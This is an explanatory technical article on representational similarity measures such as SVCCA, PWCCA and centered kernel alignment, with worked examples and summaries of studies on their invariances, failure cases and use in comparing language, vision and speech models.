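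Wider networks also converged to more similar representations, and the correlation between a pair's PWCCA distance and its test accuracy was −0.96. Width varied across the groups and could affect both, so this correlation does not show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same size. A separate set of 200 networks with various learning rates formed five clusters by distance, and these clusters largely followed the learning rate.

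Recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time, also showed the bottom-up pattern of training. In a deeper recurrent network, the plain mean gave noticeably different results from PWCCA.

These experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and used small image classifiers or recurrent networks. They explain the methods' design but are weak evidence about concept subspaces in current language models.

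### Use in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now prefer centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing whole layers of separately trained networks. The shift followed the 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues, in which the CCA methods did badly at matching corresponding layers of image networks, though they did well on transformers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of whether models forget data that developers try to remove, describes SVCCA as largely superseded by CKA for this purpose but still uses SVCCA as a second check. The two measures gave similar profiles across layers, except that SVCCA was lower for one comparison model in the final two layers.

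SVCCA remains common in comparisons of language models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) compares text embedding models. It fits the canonical directions on one set of texts and also evaluates them on a separate test set, which exposes combinations that match only by chance. As a control, it shuffles one model's vectors so that they no longer correspond to the same texts as the other model's. The correlations were consistently high across datasets and pairs of models, which supports the paper's claim that a linear map can align the models' vectors.

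Some studies apply SVCCA to individual concepts. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared concept subspaces in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The middle layers of the two models matched best. A subspace that combined "nature" and "people" scored high, while one that combined "country" and "people" scored low. The paper suggests that the models rarely group the second pair during training, but it gives no independent evidence for this, and countries and people don't seem less related than nature and people.

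*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used SVCCA to study why models miscount objects in images. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict the true count from a model's activations and another to predict the count the model would give. The SVCCA scores between the two sets of weights were close to zero for nonlinear probes and somewhat higher for linear ones. The paper concludes that the models encode the true count but use a different subspace to produce their answers.

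Low similarity between the weights of linear probes is limited evidence for this conclusion. If each row of the weight matrices represents an activation coordinate, the canonical correlations are cosines of principal angles in activation space, apart from the effect of centring. Two probes can have very different weights and still give nearly the same readings when the activations are strongly correlated. The study also computed SVCCA on activations, a useful check because it compares values over examples.

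Researchers differ in how many dimensions they keep before running CCA. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) keeps the top 10 principal components after scaling every coordinate to equal variance, while *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* keeps 200 at the first step. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the papers use the same name for the method.

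PWCCA is most visible in speech research, where it measures how well a layer encodes known properties of sound or language. *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) uses PWCCA instead of SVCCA because PWCCA needs no cut-off. In practice, researchers often apply one anyway. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) reduces each layer to 50 principal components before comparing it with 17 acoustic features, because CCA needs more samples than dimensions. It then averages the scores from both directions to make the result symmetric. Morcos and colleagues themselves removed low-variance directions before applying PWCCA to the networks with correct and shuffled labels.

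Pasad's thesis addresses overfitting more directly. Pasad compares layers of speech models with properties such as phone identity (a phone is a single speech sound), encoded as a list of 39 zeros and ones. A small constant added to the diagonal of each covariance matrix keeps the inverses stable. Using about 7,000 phone segments, Pasad fits the canonical directions on 80% of the data, chooses the constants on another 10%, and reports the correlations on the last 10%. Pasad repeats this with different splits and samples, and includes a model with random weights as a baseline. The same procedure would suit a concept subspace in a language model, with the concept's labels or another model's readings in place of the phones.

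## Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models place the same pairs of examples close together. For each model, we compute a table of the similarities between every pair of examples. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables after centering. Like canonical correlation, it compares representations by their values across a shared set of examples, but it gives high-variance directions far more weight.

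Kornblith and colleagues proposed using centered kernel alignment to compare neural networks. Statisticians already knew its linear version as the RV coefficient and as Tucker's congruence coefficient.

### Comparing tables of similarities

As before, X holds the first model's activations on n texts, with one row per text, and Y holds the second model's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the first model's activations for texts i and j.
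2. Centre both matrices. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix. In symbols, K becomes HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of n ones.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two centred matrices, add up the products, and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².
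4. Normalise: CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The four texts used earlier for canonical correlation have these Gram matrices:

| Pair of texts | Entry of K | Entry of L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 113 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 85 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −97 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −23 |
| 1 and 4 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | 19 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | −7 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | −1 |

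The columns of X and Y already have a mean of zero, so step 2 changes nothing. Each pair of different texts appears twice in a Gram matrix, so the products sum to 2 × 204 − 2 × 52 = 304. HSIC is therefore 304/9 = 33.8. The squared entries sum to 32 for K and 40,816 for L. The factors of 9 cancel in step 4, so CKA = 304/√(32 × 40,816) = 0.27. The mean squared canonical correlation for the same data was 0.68.

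Without centring, a mean shared by all the texts can dominate the score. If we give each model a third neuron that outputs 10 for every text, every entry of K and L rises by 100. The cosine between the uncentred matrices becomes 0.89, although the new neurons carry no information about the texts. Centring removes their effect and returns the score to 0.27.

The normalisation is needed because HSIC depends on the size of the activations. Doubling Y multiplies HSIC by four and leaves CKA unchanged.

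### The same score from features

Linear CKA does not require the Gram matrices. If the columns of X and Y have a mean of zero, the sum of products in step 3 is tr(KL) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). Moving Yᵀ to the front, as in the derivation of the overlap score, gives tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F. Treating the other two sums in the same way gives

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product between the activations of one neuron from each model over the texts. In the example, the four dot products are 4, 12, 0 and 12, and their squares again sum to 304. Comparing the two models over all pairs of texts is therefore equivalent to comparing them over all pairs of neurons, one from each model.

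The second form takes less computation and memory when there are many examples. With 100,000 tokens and two layers of 4,096 neurons, each Gram matrix has ten billion entries, while YᵀX has about 17 million. When the activations are too large to hold in memory, researchers can use the minibatch version from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which averages HSIC over small batches. It uses a corrected estimator because the standard one is biased for small samples.

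### Other kernels

The dot product in step 1 is one choice of kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two examples. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues choose σ as a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged. The fraction makes a large difference to the similarities:

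| σ / median distance | At half the median distance | At the median distance | At twice the median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.000004 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

With σ = 0.2, only close neighbours have a noticeable similarity, so CKA compares local structure. When σ is very large, CKA approaches linear CKA, because the kernel is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²). The squared distance expands to ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢᵀxⱼ, and centring removes every term that depends on at most one of the two examples, which leaves a multiple of the dot product.

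An RBF kernel can also detect nonlinear relations that linear CKA misses. Suppose one model has a single feature with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the other has a single feature with their squares. The first feature determines the second, but the two are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. With an RBF kernel and enough data, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

Linear and RBF kernels usually give similar results in practice. Kornblith and colleagues found this in most of their experiments, and most later work has used the linear kernel. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models and found that the average scores of model pairs under linear CKA correlated highly with those under RBF CKA with σ = 0.2.

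### Principal components weighted by variance

The difference between CKA and canonical correlation becomes clear when we write both in terms of principal components. Decompose X as UΣVᵀ, let uᵢ be the i-th column of U, and let λᵢ be the i-th squared singular value. Then uᵢ lists the values of the i-th principal component over the examples, rescaled to length 1, and λᵢ is proportional to that component's variance. The Gram matrix is K = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. In the same way, L = Σⱼ μⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ for the components of Y. The sum of products of the entries of uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ is (uᵢᵀwⱼ)², so

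linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

The mean squared canonical correlation is the sum of the same squared cosines without the weights λᵢμⱼ, divided by the smaller number of components. It equals centered kernel alignment if both representations have the same number of components and all the components have the same variance.

When the variances differ, the scores can be far apart. Let a, b and c be three uncorrelated components, and let the first representation contain a with a variance of 100 and b with a variance of 1. Here are three possible partners for it:

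| Second representation | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| a with variance 100, c with variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| c with variance 100, b with variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| a with variance 1, b with variance 100 | 1 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the shared component contributes 100 × 100 to the numerator, and the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001. In the second row, the shared component contributes only 1 × 1. The representations in the third row contain the same components with their variances swapped, so CKA is close to zero even though both canonical correlations are 1.

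The effect is strong because CKA squares the variances. Even with variances of 2 and 1, sharing the larger component gives a CKA of 0.8 and sharing the smaller one gives 0.2. The same effect explains the low score of the four texts, where y1 − y2 reproduces x1 perfectly but lies along a direction that holds only 1 percent of Y's variance.

Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting by noting that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and that networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components. The distances between examples depend mainly on these components, and the success of methods such as image style transfer suggests that the distances are meaningful. A measure that ignores variance would score two networks that match only in their large components the same as two that match only in their small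 ones.

These arguments apply to whole layers. As with PWCCA, a concept that lies along low-variance directions has little effect on the CKA score unless we first project the activations onto a concept subspace. If we project onto two weekday planes in which the days are evenly spaced around a circle, CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should resemble the corresponding layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the corresponding layer scored highest under each measure.

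| Measure | Correct layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 | 80.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

With nine layers to choose from, random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. Most of the CCA methods were no more accurate than that, and mean CCA was much less accurate, so it must have systematically picked the wrong layers. A likely reason is that the layers of these networks differ greatly in width, and a wider layer has more combinations to correlate with. Other cut-offs for SVCCA did not improve its accuracy. HSIC and CKA have the same numerator, so the gap between them comes entirely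 from the normalisation.

The results on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, were much closer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models from English to German, each with 12 sublayers in its encoder, and compared their activations on 75,804 tokens. They repeated the test at four points within each sublayer:

| Measure | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
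|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |

Guessing would score about 8 percent here, so every measure does better than chance. Both versions of CCA score higher than linear CKA at three of the four points. The exception is the point after the scaling step, which multiplies each coordinate by its own constant. Such scaling does not affect CCA, so CCA cannot use the differences in scale between sublayers that affect CKA.

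The Transformer layers all had the same width, and the examples far outnumbered the neurons. CCA's failure on the image networks therefore looks more like a result of unfavourable conditions than a general weakness. For language models, the test gives no reason to prefer linear CKA to CCA when there are enough tokens. CKA with an RBF kernel (σ = 0.4) did better than linear CKA at every point, which makes the field's near-exclusive use of the linear kernel harder to justify.

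### High similarity from a few examples

CKA is also popular for comparing the layers of a single network. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last one. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped rising less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly interprets high CKA between late layers as evidence that the layers refine the features little. The paper adds that a high score means only that the geometry is similar, not that a layer copies its input unchanged.

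A few inputs can also cause high CKA scores between layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported that very wide or deep image networks contain long runs of layers whose representations are almost identical according to CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small number of images. In the affected layers, one principal component held most of the variance, and a few images had values on it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. When one component dominates both layers, the formula above reduces to a single squared cosine, (u₁ᵀw₁)². The same images dominated layer after layer, so the cosine was close to 1.

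The dominant images shared simple features. In one training run they all had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. A plain blue square produced even larger activations in the first network than the original images did. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10 percent of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1 percent was enough.

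The few dominant images differed between training runs, so CKA between two networks of the same design was low in the same layers that these images made look alike within each network. Changing the kernel does not avoid the problem, since every kernel that Nguyen and colleagues tried was sensitive to these images, though the linear one produced the strongest blocks. The simplest precaution is to recompute CKA without the examples that have the largest activations.

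### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far a simple shift can lower the score. Take a centred set of activations X, and make a copy in which a share ρ of the points stays in place while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

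(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √D,

where m is the mean of the points that stay, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points in X, and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio. The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if a single component holds all the variance and p if p components share it equally.

This limit follows from the weighted formula. After a large shift, almost all of the copy's variance lies in one component, which separates the points that moved from those that stayed. CKA then measures only how strongly this division appears in the original data.

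Moving a single point can greatly lower CKA. If the point originally has a typical length, CKA approaches √D/(n − 1) as the point moves farther away, where D is the participation ratio of the original activations and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 100, two sets of activations that agree on 9,999 examples can have a CKA of about 0.001.

Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the representations of one class of images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier still labelled more than 90 percent of images correctly from either the original or the shifted representations, but the CKA between the two fell rapidly towards 0. Shifting just one image out of 10,000 also brought CKA close to 0, but the shift had to be thousands of units long.

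They also trained a network to produce patterns of CKA scores that they chose, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9 percent at the start, 85.5 percent after they maximised the similarity between all pairs of layers, and 85.4 percent after they minimised it. Accuracy also stayed above 85 percent when they made the grids of layer-by-layer scores resemble pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the network with maximised similarity, training had moved part of one class far away from the other images. The theorem describes this kind of shift, although they had not built it into the training.

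Whether a low score after such a shift is an error depends on the question. The shift changes the distances between examples, which CKA compares, and is irrelevant only to a later layer that ignores its direction. Davari and colleagues write that they don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general, because some of these changes may not occur in many applications. Their manipulated networks are the weaker part of the case against CKA, since researchers rarely compare models trained to manipulate the CKA score. The outlier result is more worrying, because the dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found arose in ordinary training.

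Davari and colleagues also compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and one that was not trained at all. In the early layers, CKA was relatively high in both comparisons, although the filters looked completely different. Random filters can preserve the distances between images fairly well, so the scores may correctly describe the geometry, but they are not evidence that the networks learned the same features.

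### High scores without the relevant variables

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, looked for data that score well on similarity measures but lack the important content. They used recordings from five experiments on monkeys, in which the neurons encoded variables such as the direction of a reach or whether the animal had to attend to colour or motion. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an artificial dataset step by step to raise its similarity score with a recording. As they did this, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the experimental variables from the artificial data.

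For one of the recordings, the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the real neurons, even though the CKA between the artificial data and the recording was near 1. The optimisation reproduced the recording's components in order of variance, starting with the largest, and Cloos and colleagues found that CKA can be near its maximum when the data match only the first component.

They also derived how much the score falls if we replace a single component k with noise of equal variance. CKA becomes approximately

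Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

Suppose one component holds 50 percent of a layer's variance and 50 others hold 1 percent each. Replacing one of the small components with noise lowers CKA from 1 to 0.9996. Replacing all 50 lowers it only to 0.98, although half of the variance is now noise. A concept stored in one of those components could be missing from the second model without visibly changing the score.

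A measure based on rotation is less extreme. The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after we rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible. Normalized Bures similarity, a closely related score, depends on the variances rather than their squares. In the example, this score would fall to 0.99 after one replacement and to 0.5 after all 50. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two measures together on one of the recordings, they found that high Procrustes similarity guaranteed high CKA, but not the reverse.

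These experiments show what is possible when CKA is high, but not what usually happens in trained networks. Two networks with a CKA of 0.98 may well share most of their small components too. But CKA's insensitivity to small components is not limited to artificial data. Davari and colleagues cite experiments by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt in which removing low-variance components barely changed CKA, even when it made classifiers trained on the activations much less accurate.

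There is also no general threshold for a good score. In one recording, the experimental variables became readable at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, and for any one measure this score differed between recordings. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computed CKA between its vision models on 23 image datasets and found a similar dependence on data. Scores were stable for pairs of models with very high or very low averages, but varied considerably across datasets for pairs in the middle.

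### CKA as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret CKA in a way that helps explain these results. Let z be a list of n target values, such as a concept label for each text. We choose weights w to give the readout Xw a large dot product with z, while penalising the squared length of w. The best w is proportional to Xᵀz, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀz = Kz. The second model's readout is proportional to Lz, and the dot product of the two readouts is proportional to zᵀKLz.

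For random targets z whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average of zᵀKLz is proportional to tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Normalising by the average squared length of each model's readouts gives linear CKA.

The same argument leads to canonical correlation if we penalise the size of the readout Xw instead of the size of the weights. The normalised average is then the mean squared canonical correlation, at least for representations of equal width. Mixing the two penalties gives a family of measures between CCA and CKA.

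Suppose the concept label for the four texts is z = (1, 1, −1, −1), which equals x1. The first model's readout matches it perfectly under either penalty. In the second model, CCA's penalty selects y1 − y2, which also equals the label. The penalty on weights selects y1 alone, because Yᵀz = (4, 0), and y1 has a correlation of only 0.20 with the label. Both models contain the concept, but the second encodes it as a small difference between two neurons with large, nearly identical activations.

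CKA is therefore an average over all possible targets, in which targets that can be read out with small weights count most. A concept is only one of these targets, so CKA can be high even if the readouts for that concept disagree. Harvey and colleagues suggest that zᵀKLz for a fixed target z could be useful for testing specific hypotheses. For research on concepts, setting z to the concept's labels and normalising the result would be more informative than computing CKA between whole layers.

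They also prove that, after suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. This asymmetry fits what Cloos and colleagues observed.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) goes further and ignores geometry altogether. It defines two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. By this definition, the two representations with swapped variances are identical, although their CKA is 0.02. Kornblith and colleagues had already objected that measures based on mutual information would rate the first and last layers of a network as equivalent if all its layers were invertible, because every layer would contain the same information about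 the input. A practical version has to limit what kind of readout counts, which again requires a choice much like that between the two penalties.

### Which measure wins where

The largest comparison of these measures is Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures on graph, language and vision models. It has six tests, in which a good measure should:

- give lower similarity to models whose accuracy differs more;
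- give lower similarity to models whose individual predictions differ more;
- separate models trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random ones;
- separate models that rely to different degrees on a planted shortcut, a feature that gives away the label;
- separate models trained with different amounts of data augmentation, which means altering the training inputs without changing their labels;
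- give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in one model.

No measure was best for all three types of model. Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision models. This little-used measure is based on how many of each example's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Similar neighbour-based measures did well for graph models. SVCCA did not stand out for any of the three.

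CKA ranked first among language models but did not do well on every test. On BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, its scores closely followed the distance between layers, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.48 for differences in predictions and −0.06 for differences in accuracy. CKA scored 0.38 out of 1 at separating models by their reliance on shortcuts, while all three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64.

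Overall ranks also don't reliably predict how well a measure will do on a particular model. On a ResNet-18 image network, CKA beat Jaccard similarity on three tests, tied on two and lost on one, although Jaccard similarity ranked higher for vision as a whole. Klabunde and colleagues compared only the final hidden layers of classifiers, except in the layer-distance test, so CKA's first place in language may not hold for concept subspaces in the middle layers of a language model.

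## What each measure ignores and what it registers

Two measures often give conflicting results for the same pair of representations because a change that affects one score doesn't affect the other. A measure is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its score.

The table below shows how each measure responds to eight changes. For principal angles, each change applies to the activation space that both subspaces share, except in the row on separate rotations. For the other measures, each change applies to one layer's activations, or to the readings from one concept subspace, unless the row mentions both. PWCCA takes its weights from the changed layer. "Changes" means that the score can change, not that it always does.

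| Change | Principal angles | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New orthonormal basis within a subspace | same | same | same | changes | same |
| One rotation of both representations | same | same | same | changes | same |
| Separate rotations | changes | same | same | changes | same |
| Uniform scaling | same | same | same | same | same |
| Scaling of single axes | changes | same | depends on cut-off | changes | changes |
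| Any invertible linear map | changes | same | depends on cut-off | changes | changes |
| Shift of the mean | depends on estimator | same | same | same | same |
| Duplicated features | changes | same | depends on cut-off | changes | changes |

Uniform scaling does not affect principal angles, because they compare subspaces, which have directions but no size. Rotating the two representations separately changes the angles, because their coordinates no longer match. Duplicating a coordinate makes every difference in that coordinate count twice. For example, adding a copy of e3 increases the angle between the two planes from 60 to 68 degrees. Shifting the mean matters only if the estimator does not center the data.

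CCA depends only on the span of the columns in sample space, so applying an invertible linear map to the columns or duplicating one of them doesn't change the canonical correlations. Their average must be taken over the number of linearly independent columns, because if it were divided by the number of neurons, duplicating a neuron would lower the score.

SVCCA has the same invariance only if the cut-off keeps the same subspace, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Suppose one layer contains two uncorrelated features, a with a variance of 199 and b with a variance of 1, and another layer contains b and an unrelated feature c in equal amounts. A cut-off of 99 percent drops b from the first layer, because a alone holds 99.5 percent of the variance, and the score is 0. Multiplying b by 1.4 leaves the score at 0, because a still holds more than 99 percent. Multiplying b by 10 raises its variance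 to 100, so SVCCA keeps it and the score rises to 0.5. Without the cut-off, the mean canonical correlation is 0.5 in all three cases. A rotation cannot change the score this way, because it does not change the variances of the principal components.

PWCCA is not even invariant to rotation, because its weights sum the absolute dot products of each canonical variable with single neurons. A signal of size 1 in one neuron adds 1 to the sum. After a rotation of 45 degrees, two neurons carry about 0.71 each and together add about 1.41. However, an invertible map of the layer that does not supply the weights leaves the score unchanged. Similarly, in linear regression, the share of X's variance that Y explains does not change under an invertible map of Y.

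Linear CKA is unchanged by rotations but depends on how large the activations are along each direction. Duplicating a neuron doubles its contribution to the Gram matrix, just as multiplying its activations by √2 would.

A measure that ignores both rotations and the scaling of single axes must ignore every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues derive this from the singular value decomposition, which splits any such map into a rotation, a scaling of single axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). A measure that ignores each step ignores the whole map. Measures that ignore rotations therefore either register the relative scale of directions, as CKA does, or ignore it, as CCA does.

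### Two opposite cases

Suppose a layer stores the day of the week twice. At each token that names a day, coordinates 1 and 2 hold (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's angle, and coordinates 3 and 4 hold the same two numbers. The plane of coordinates 1 and 2 is orthogonal to the plane of coordinates 3 and 4, so both principal angles are 90 degrees and the overlap score is 0. But the readings from the two planes are identical for every text, so both canonical correlations and CKA are 1.

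CKA is 1 only if the copy has the same proportions as the original. If coordinate 3 holds 3 cos θ instead of cos θ, the canonical correlations are still 1, but CKA falls to 0.78.

When the two copies are exact, the layer's activations fill the plane spanned by (e1 + e3)/√2 and (e2 + e4)/√2. Principal component analysis of the whole layer would find this plane rather than either copy's subspace. The plane lies at 45 degrees to each subspace and has an overlap of 0.5 with each. Separating the copies requires other information, such as the output weights of the attention heads that write them.

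For the opposite case, suppose each prompt mentions a day and a month, and the model represents each on a circle in the plane of e1 and e2, the day at the token that names the day and the month at the token that names the month. The concept subspaces are identical, so the overlap score is 1. To compare the readings, we pair the two tokens from each prompt. Over 84 prompts that cover every combination of seven days and twelve months once, each linear reading of the day has a correlation of exactly 0 with each linear reading of the month, so the canonical correlations and CKA are all 0. With randomly chosen combinations, these values are close to 0 if there are many prompts.

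Principal angles describe where a model stores a concept. Canonical correlation tests whether a linear map can turn one set of readings into the other, and CKA tests whether both representations place the same examples close together. The amount of overlap between two subspaces is not evidence of whether they hold the same information.

### Similar hierarchies in different subspaces

Both canonical correlation and CKA need paired examples, which some comparisons between concepts lack. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four language models, across five domains (locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms). For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from the model's activation for an item to its activation for the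 item's parent. The map's main input directions span the subspace that the hierarchy uses.

The overlap score between these subspaces was consistently lower across domains than within a domain. However, the concepts seemed to be arranged similarly in each domain. They clustered by branch of the hierarchy, such as Africa or Asia, and separated by depth within each branch.

CKA could not test this similarity, because nothing in the location hierarchy corresponds to a dolphin. Sakata and colleagues instead used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. It joins points within a certain distance of one another, gradually increases this distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and close. Two clouds with similar records have a similar shape, even if they lie in different subspaces and their points stand for different things. In Llama 3.1 8B, the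 distance between the records of two hierarchical domains was typically between 0.3 and 2.5, compared with around 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

Unlike CCA, persistent homology depends on the distances between points, so stretching a representation can change the record it produces. But it does not use the identity of the points, so two domains can have similar records even if depth or branch plays a different role in each. The comparison with ordinary nouns is also uneven, because the points for the hierarchies were averages over many items, which the researchers had passed through an inverse of the learned map, while the points for the nouns were raw activations. This processing may account for some of the similarity between hierarchies. Repeating the processing on items with randomly assigned parents would show how much.

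### When CKA depends on an arbitrary choice

CKA can also be below 1 for two networks that encode the same variable equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example in which four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if that cosine is negative. Two such networks can differ in φ, the angle at which the set of preferred directions starts, but a linear readout recovers the stimulus exactly for any φ.

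With four test stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and φ = 0, each stimulus activates a single neuron, so the four responses are perpendicular to one another. With φ = 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71. Adjacent stimuli share one of these neurons, so their responses have a dot product of 0.5. The CKA between the two versions is √(2/3), or about 0.82, the lowest value that any two choices of φ produce on these stimuli.

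The size of the effect depends on the test stimuli. Over all directions on the circle, the same two versions have a CKA of 0.94. CCA does not remove the problem, because the four canonical correlations over the circle are 1, 1, 0.89 and 0. The two perfect correlations come from the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the stimulus, which the readout recovers. The other two come from the bends in the responses, where a neuron switches on or off. These bends occur at different stimuli in the two versions, and no linear map can move them.

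Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their starting angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the starting angle (0.03).

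Using more neurons weakens the effect. In the example above, the cosine similarity between adjacent test stimuli varies by 0.5 as φ changes, compared with 0.10 for eight neurons of the same tuning width and 0.02 for 16. But a large layer can still have few distinct neurons. In networks with 15 hidden neurons, noisy training sometimes aligned the neurons along four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four of them.

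The researchers call this dependence a confound but add that it may be useful for some questions. The versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so φ matters if upright images have a special meaning. The problem does not arise for the weekday circle if it is flat and evenly spaced, because shifting every day by the same angle only rotates the plane, and both CCA and CKA ignore rotations.

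### The same function with a CKA near zero

Duplicated features can lower CKA much further. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) construct two networks, A and B, that compute the same function from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. Network A has M copies of feature 1 and one of feature 2, while network B has one copy of feature 1 and M of feature 2. Each network splits the outgoing weight of its duplicated feature equally among the copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both.

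Feature 1 has a total variance of M in network A and 1 in network B, and the reverse holds for feature 2. The variance-weighted formula for CKA gives

CKA = (M × 1 + 1 × M) / (M² + 1) = 2M / (M² + 1).

This is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. The canonical correlations are 1 in every case, because an invertible linear map turns one network's activations into the other's.

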